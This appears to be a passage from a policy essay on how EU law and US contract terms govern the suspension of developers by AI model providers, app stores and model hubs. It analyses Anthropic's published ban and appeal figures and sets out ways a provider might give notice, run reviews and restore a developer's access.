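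Under the EU's platform-to-business Regulation, an intermediary that cuts off a business must give reasons that refer to specific facts and to the term the business broke. The briefing *Increasing transparency and fairness for business users on online platforms* explains that the reasons must be detailed enough for the business to judge whether it can challenge the decision. All but small intermediaries must also run a free complaints system. The Regulation protects only businesses established in the EU that sell to consumers there, so a developer based in the US can't rely on it.

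The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers hosting services, which are companies that store information for their users. When a host removes content or closes an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, Article 17 requires it to give reasons by the time the restriction starts. The host must state the facts, the law or term it relied on, the ways to contest the decision and whether it used automated means. Under Article 20, hosts that also publish the content, except small ones, must accept complaints for at least six months and can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. The user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding.

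| Service | P2B Regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | No, because it doesn't connect businesses with consumers | Probably not for requests and answers; possibly for files the developer has stored |
| Model hub | Probably not, if it mainly serves other developers | Yes, though a small hub needn't run a complaints system |
| App store | Yes | Yes |

The European Audiovisual Observatory confirms that the P2B Regulation covers Google Play and Apple's App Store and excludes platforms that don't facilitate direct transactions between businesses and consumers. The row for model hubs is an inference from the definitions, and a court might decide otherwise about a hub that sold finished apps. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of its Claude.ai service as covered by that Act.

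The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons applies only when a restriction is based on what the user posted. If a hub excluded Brackley because Brackley had a new Chinese owner, the hub might not have to explain its decision under that Act.

### Whether the EU has repealed the P2B Regulation

The EU's official law database still marked the Regulation as in force in September 2026. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the Regulation's repeal among the European Commission's proposed changes.

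The Commission's plan would keep the rules on notice and complaints until the end of 2032. A draft by the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, would keep those rules with no end date and delete a list of other articles instead. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) explains that the draft would also keep a review every three years. But the June draft deletes the articles on mediation and on data. According to legalblog.ie's *Online Intermediation [EU]*, platforms currently have to disclose whether they keep access to a business's data after the contract ends.

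On 21 October, the Council agreed a position that would repeal only parts of the Regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. As of 24 November, Parliament still had to adopt its position before talks could go ahead, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An app developer in the EU can therefore still demand 30 days' notice, and would keep that right for years under either plan.

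### What US contracts offer

A developer that uses a model API must rely mostly on its contract. ConductAtlas reads Anthropic's API usage policy as imposing no duty to warn a customer, hear an appeal or allow time to correct a fault before ending access. But the agreement also includes Anthropic's commercial terms, which in 2025 required the company to give 30 days' notice if it ended the contract without cause. If it suspected a breach, it could suspend the customer first and had to make only reasonable efforts to send written notice.

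A customer that had done nothing wrong got about the same notice as under the P2B Regulation, while a customer suspected of wrongdoing could lose access without notice. An app store in the EU can also suspend a developer without advance notice, but it must give the specific facts behind the suspension and usually offer a complaints procedure. An app store can't contract out of the Regulation, whereas a model provider can rewrite its standard terms.

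### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives how many accounts the company banned between January and June 2026, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. An appeal here is a banned user's request for a review. The table adds earlier figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and January 2026 update.

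| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

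In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. This could be because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or reversed one large batch of bad bans. The grounds for bans may also have changed, since the 2025 pages mention only the usage policy, while the 2026 pages add breaches of contract and use from unsupported regions.

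Neither ratio gives the rate of wrongful bans, because the published figures don't show how many wrongly banned users never appealed. Some users don't bother, and others may not know how. Suppose that 1% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, half of those 114,000 users appealed, and reviewers recognised 74% of the mistakes. Anthropic would overturn about 42,000 bans. It would also overturn about 42,000 if 5% were wrong but only a tenth of those 570,000 users appealed.

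The share of appeals that succeed overstates the share of bans that were wrong if innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones. Reviewers also uphold some wrongful bans and overturn some justified ones, and some of the decisions in one period concern bans from the period before.

A random audit would be more informative. If outside reviewers re-examined 400 randomly chosen bans, whether or not the users had appealed, and found 8 wrong, the share of wrongful bans would probably be between 1% and 4%. They should sample developers separately, because Anthropic's totals combine companies that have thousands of customers with people who have just opened free accounts.

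Anthropic also has to review a great many appeals. At 15 minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take 99,500 hours, or six months' work for about 110 people. The campaign No AI Lockout argues that people should get a real review and a real reason without having to attract public attention. A provider could meet that demand with less work by sending the facts with the first notice, since some guilty users would then drop the appeal and innocent ones could send the right evidence straight away.

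### How much to tell a suspected offender

Providers have a good reason to keep some details secret. If a reseller of stolen access learns that a shared payment card linked its accounts, it will use a different card for each account next time.

A notice can describe the conduct without revealing how the provider detected it, which is the information that needs protecting. A guilty developer already knows that it sent 3,100 requests about breaking into computers, so it learns little from reading this in a notice. An innocent developer learns what it has to explain. The Digital Services Act similarly requires a host to disclose that it used automated means, but not to explain how the software works.

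It is sometimes hard to tell developers what they did wrong without revealing how it was detected. Anthropic's case against the Chinese developers rested on similarities between thousands of accounts, and a full explanation to one account holder would reveal part of the pattern. An independent reviewer could see all the evidence in confidence and check whether that account fit the pattern.

This would catch some mistakes, such as confusing two companies with similar names. It would work less well when only the developer knows the missing fact, such as a contract that permitted the 3,100 requests. The reviewer would therefore have to give Brackley at least the dates and the targets. If even those were too sensitive, the reviewer could ask Brackley to list all its authorised security work and compare the list with the secret evidence.

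A reviewer whom the provider chooses and pays also has a reason to agree with it. Fixed terms and published reversal rates would help.

In Europe, individuals can also use data-protection law to seek reasons for a decision. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, an Amsterdam appeal court in 2023 ordered the taxi platforms Uber and Ola to give drivers meaningful information about certain automated decisions. A self-employed developer could try this too, but a company can't, because the law protects individuals. The article warns that the Digital Omnibus might let platforms refuse requests made to gather evidence for a dispute.

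### Giving access back

How a provider restores access should depend on why it is doing so. If Brackley proves that its customer had permission, the provider made a mistake and should restore everything immediately, without conditions. If a thief misused Brackley's key, Brackley first has to find out how the thief got it. If Brackley was at fault, the provider should state in writing what Brackley must change and who will check. An outside test, like the one Anthropic reported for Fable 5, is more convincing than a self-audit like FoloToy's.

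Brackley should normally get new keys. Google allows a deleted key to be restored, but that would also restore access for any thief who had a copy. Re-enabling the old key saves Brackley from installing a new one everywhere, but it makes sense only after a short, mistaken suspension in which nobody suspected a leak. The provider should also check that nobody added an administrator or a service account during its investigation.

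After a real fault, the provider can raise Brackley's limits in stages, perhaps starting at a tenth of its old traffic, and restore the agent last. Low limits reduce the damage if the fault comes back, but they make it harder to tell whether Brackley has fixed it. Suppose the agent used to cause an incident every ten days on average, at random. Even if Brackley had changed nothing, it would have about a 50% chance of going a week without an incident and a 5% chance of going 30 days. At a tenth of the traffic, incidents would presumably be a tenth as frequent, so an equally convincing test would take 300 days. The provider should use the low limit for a few days to catch obvious problems, then monitor closely for a month after the agent returns to full traffic. It should set an end date for the monitoring so that Brackley doesn't stay under suspicion indefinitely.

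Finally, the provider should write to every reseller, hub and AI company that received notice of the ban to say that it has been lifted, and whether the provider was wrong about Brackley or Brackley has corrected a fault. Resellers risk less by ignoring a correction than by ignoring a ban, so the provider should ask each recipient to confirm that it has reopened Brackley's access. Brackley should also send a test request through every route it had before the ban.
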